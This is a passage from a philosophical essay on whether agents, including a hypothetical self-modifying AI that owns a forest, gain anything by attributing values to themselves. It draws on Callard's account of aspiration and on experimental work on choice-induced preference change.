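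However, a version that has deleted the commitment may regard its predecessor's avowal as history, as the gambler might. The neighbour gains a ground for complaint, but she may still lose the wood. Avowal also works best for attitudes held for reasons. If we ask the paperclip machine whether paperclips are worth having, it may have nothing to deliberate about, because it simply scores them. People can also sincerely avow something without living up to it, as Jahn and Beck's teacher would if she avowed that girls are as good at mathematics as boys.

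Callard is interested in people who aren't yet in a position to make up their minds. Suppose a woman who knows little about opera suspects that it has something she can't hear yet. She goes every month, struggles to stay interested, and tries to listen properly without knowing exactly what that involves. Callard calls this aspiration. One side of the woman's reason for going appeals to her as she is now, perhaps because she enjoys the company, but only the person she is becoming will fully understand the other side.

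On Callard's view, the woman's present values depend on those of the person she is trying to be. We can tell whether her half-formed liking for Verdi is a real beginning or a misunderstanding only by the standards of the listener she hopes to become. Her present desires and ideas can cause what she does, while the later self provides the standard for whether they succeed, so the future doesn't have to cause the past. Callard thinks this also solves the dilemma about self-creation, because the new value can be the woman's own work without following from her old ones.

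The usual test of "I value X" is whether later versions live up to it. An aspirant's present value instead has to live up to only one later version. If a later version of the woman gives up after three performances, that version shows that she failed, but not that she was wrong about what she was trying to value.

This is harder to apply to an agent with many possible successors. Suppose the forest owner aspires to understand forests better. One later version might think forests are best left alone, and another might think they need people to cut and replant them. Each could see the owner's present efforts as an imperfect grasp of its own view, and there may be no fact about the present agent that settles which version is right. An agent that can install a love of opera by flipping a switch also has no need to aspire, so it would skip the gradual work that, for Callard, makes the new value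 the aspirant's own.

### Whether choosing changes what people like

If people partly make their values by interpreting their own behaviour, choosing something should make them like it more. Psychologists have tested this since 1956 with Jack Brehm's free-choice design. Participants rate or rank a set of items, choose between pairs, and then rate or rank the items again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down. Psychologists call this change spreading.

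One explanation is cognitive dissonance. People feel uncomfortable about the good points of what they rejected, so they come to think less of it. Another is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which Benson-Tilsen considers similar to his own idea. It holds that people infer their own preferences from their behaviour, much as they would a stranger's. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys a shampoo on special offer and later forgets the offer. She remembers buying the shampoo, concludes that she must like it, and buys it again.

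However, Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), pointed out that spreading can occur even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's true liking is 60 for one poster and 50 for another, but her ratings are slightly unreliable and she first gives both 55. She will probably choose the one she likes more, and her second ratings will on average be 60 and 50, which is a spread of 10 points even though her preferences stayed the same.

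To test this, Chen and Risen asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice. All the students chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half of them between the two rankings and half after both. The chosen and rejected prints moved 2.20 places apart for the first group and 1.75 for the second, which hadn't chosen yet. The difference wasn't statistically significant. In a second experiment, 100 students expected to receive the print they chose. The prints moved 1.94 and 0.94 places apart, and this difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

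Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof was wrong in general. Stable preferences don't always produce positive spreading, though they do when the two items start with identical ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi agreed that the design was flawed but thought the older results were still informative because they pointed so consistently in one direction. Later work supports this view. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and reports an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence of publication bias.

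So choosing probably does change preferences somewhat, but perhaps not because people look back at what they chose. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, ran five experiments in which people rated snacks from 1 to 100. In the first, participants rated 100 snacks, chose between 50 pairs and rated them again. The chosen and rejected snacks moved 2.82 points apart. In the other four, participants did a different task between the first two sets of ratings and didn't yet know they would have to choose. Lee and Holyoak then used their eventual choices to calculate how far the chosen and rejected snacks had already moved apart between those ratings.

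| Task between the ratings | Participants analysed | Spreading (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two snacks | 50 | 4.20 |
| Say how similarly you would like two snacks | 44 | 3.19 |
| Say how similar two snacks are | 48 | 2.22 |
| See two snacks and say what time of day you would eat one of them | 51 | 1.73 |
| See one snack and say what time of day you would eat it | 55 | 1.18 |

The 4.20, from the first experiment, is probably too high because it includes only the 30 pairs that spread most there. Lee and Holyoak used the same pairs in the other four experiments. The 1.18 isn't significantly different from zero (p = 0.068). People in the last four experiments also rated the snacks twice before choosing, like Chen and Risen's second group, so unreliable ratings could account for some of their spreading. Lee and Holyoak reply that this wouldn't explain why spreading gets smaller as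 the task becomes less like a choice. That trend is therefore better evidence than any single figure, and they conclude that just thinking about the options can shift people's ratings.

This fits poorly with the idea that people infer their aims from their own behaviour, because saying when you would eat a cracker hardly reveals an aim. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, also found that spreading begins before people report their choice and partly fades soon afterwards. Some of their 178 participants rated both snacks while still deciding. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe how this might work. Someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange highly because both are tasty. When she has to choose, she thinks about health and picks the orange, and health still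 counts for more when she rates them again. She doesn't need to conclude anything about herself. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, which reports seven experiments with 189 infants too young to talk, likewise presents the effect as not depending on saying what one likes.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested whether choosing has any effect by itself. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was randomly either clearly better or clearly worse, so the choice was obvious and revealed nothing about their tastes. They then chose between the target and a third lottery, where neither was clearly better. They picked the target almost equally often whether they had previously chosen or rejected it. This doesn't refute Benson-Tilsen, because a sensible person wouldn't infer her tastes from an obvious choice, but it does suggest that choosing alone isn't enough. By contrast,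 *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) found that the best way to predict a series of food choices was to assume that each chosen item gained value and each rejected one lost it.

A shift of three points could reverse someone's preference between snacks she rated 60 and 58, but not between snacks she rated 90 and 20. The shifts also show little sign of compounding. When participants in Lee and Holyoak's last four experiments finally made their choices, their ratings spread reliably further apart in only two of the four.

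The participants in these experiments kept the same brains and concepts while their ratings moved a little. Radical self-modification is a different kind of change, because an agent that deletes its concept of a forest or reverses its utility function could also rewrite the process by which it interprets its past and forms new preferences. The experiments give us no reason to expect a value to survive such a rewrite.

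### Doing without talk of one's own values

An agent that accepted the argument could still function day to day. *Why Do I Think I Have Values?*, a speculative online post, suggests that people don't maximise anything but follow strategies, and only think of themselves as having values. The post traces this self-image to the need to predict rivals. Assuming that a rival pursues his goals competently makes him fairly easy to predict, and any mistakes are usually safe, because overestimating a threat is less dangerous than underestimating it. People then apply the same method to themselves. One commenter doubted that most people see themselves this way, and reported having only a fuzzy list of wishes with shifting priorities.

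Whether or not the post is right about people, an agent can use a standard without having any beliefs about it. A cook can salt soup until it tastes right without considering how much salt she likes. A machine with a utility function in a box can pick the action that scores highest without representing the function as its own.

An agent that owns oaks could put them into a trust before it modifies itself, without having the thought "I value oaks". It would need a forecast that its successor will cut them down, which it might get by running a copy of the successor, and a utility function that scores standing oaks higher than felled ones.

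Without a short summary of its values, though, the agent might have to simulate itself again for every new kind of case. It couldn't tell Alice or the neighbour what it cares about, but it could show them its source code and let them work that out. It would also be worse at noticing damage. If a fault deleted its care for the forest, the next version might sell the wood without suspecting anything. A written note that it valued the forest would reveal the discrepancy, although the new version would have to care enough to act on it.

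People might lose more if Benson-Tilsen is right that they get many of their goals from interpreting their own behaviour. He suggests that nihilism could be an acknowledged failure of this process. A person who stopped interpreting herself would still eat when hungry and pull her hand away from a hot stove, because these tendencies don't depend on self-interpretation. But she might help a neighbour several times without ever coming to care about him.

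### Pointless by what standard?

One might object that the argument's conclusion defeats itself. Something is pointless if it serves no relevant aim. An agent that concludes that it is pointless to attribute values to itself must therefore be judging by some aim, which it seems to have attributed to itself.

An aim can guide an agent that doesn't attribute the aim to itself. A chess program stops examining a line of play when it finds that the line loses the queen. The aim of winning determines which lines it abandons, but the program doesn't need to contain the statement "I want to win". A self-modifying agent could likewise stop making calculations about its own values when it finds that they take time without improving its choices.

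An agent must be able to act on some aims without first attributing them to itself. Suppose it had to attribute every aim to itself before acting on it. Attributing an aim is also something the agent does, so if it did this for a purpose, it would first have to attribute that purpose to itself, and so on without end, so it could never begin.

Unlike the chess program, our agent argues that self-attribution is pointless. It can avoid contradicting itself by making a conditional claim, such as "If an agent aims to protect a wood, saying so won't help", which doesn't attribute any aim to the speaker. But the claim may be false. If the forest owner tells its neighbour that it values the wood, she might offer to watch for trespassers while it is away.

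The agent would also have to defend a similar claim about every other aim it has. It could do this without contradiction by trying self-attribution and seeing whether its choices improved. But to work through its aims one at a time, it would need a list of them, which would give it a use for self-attribution.
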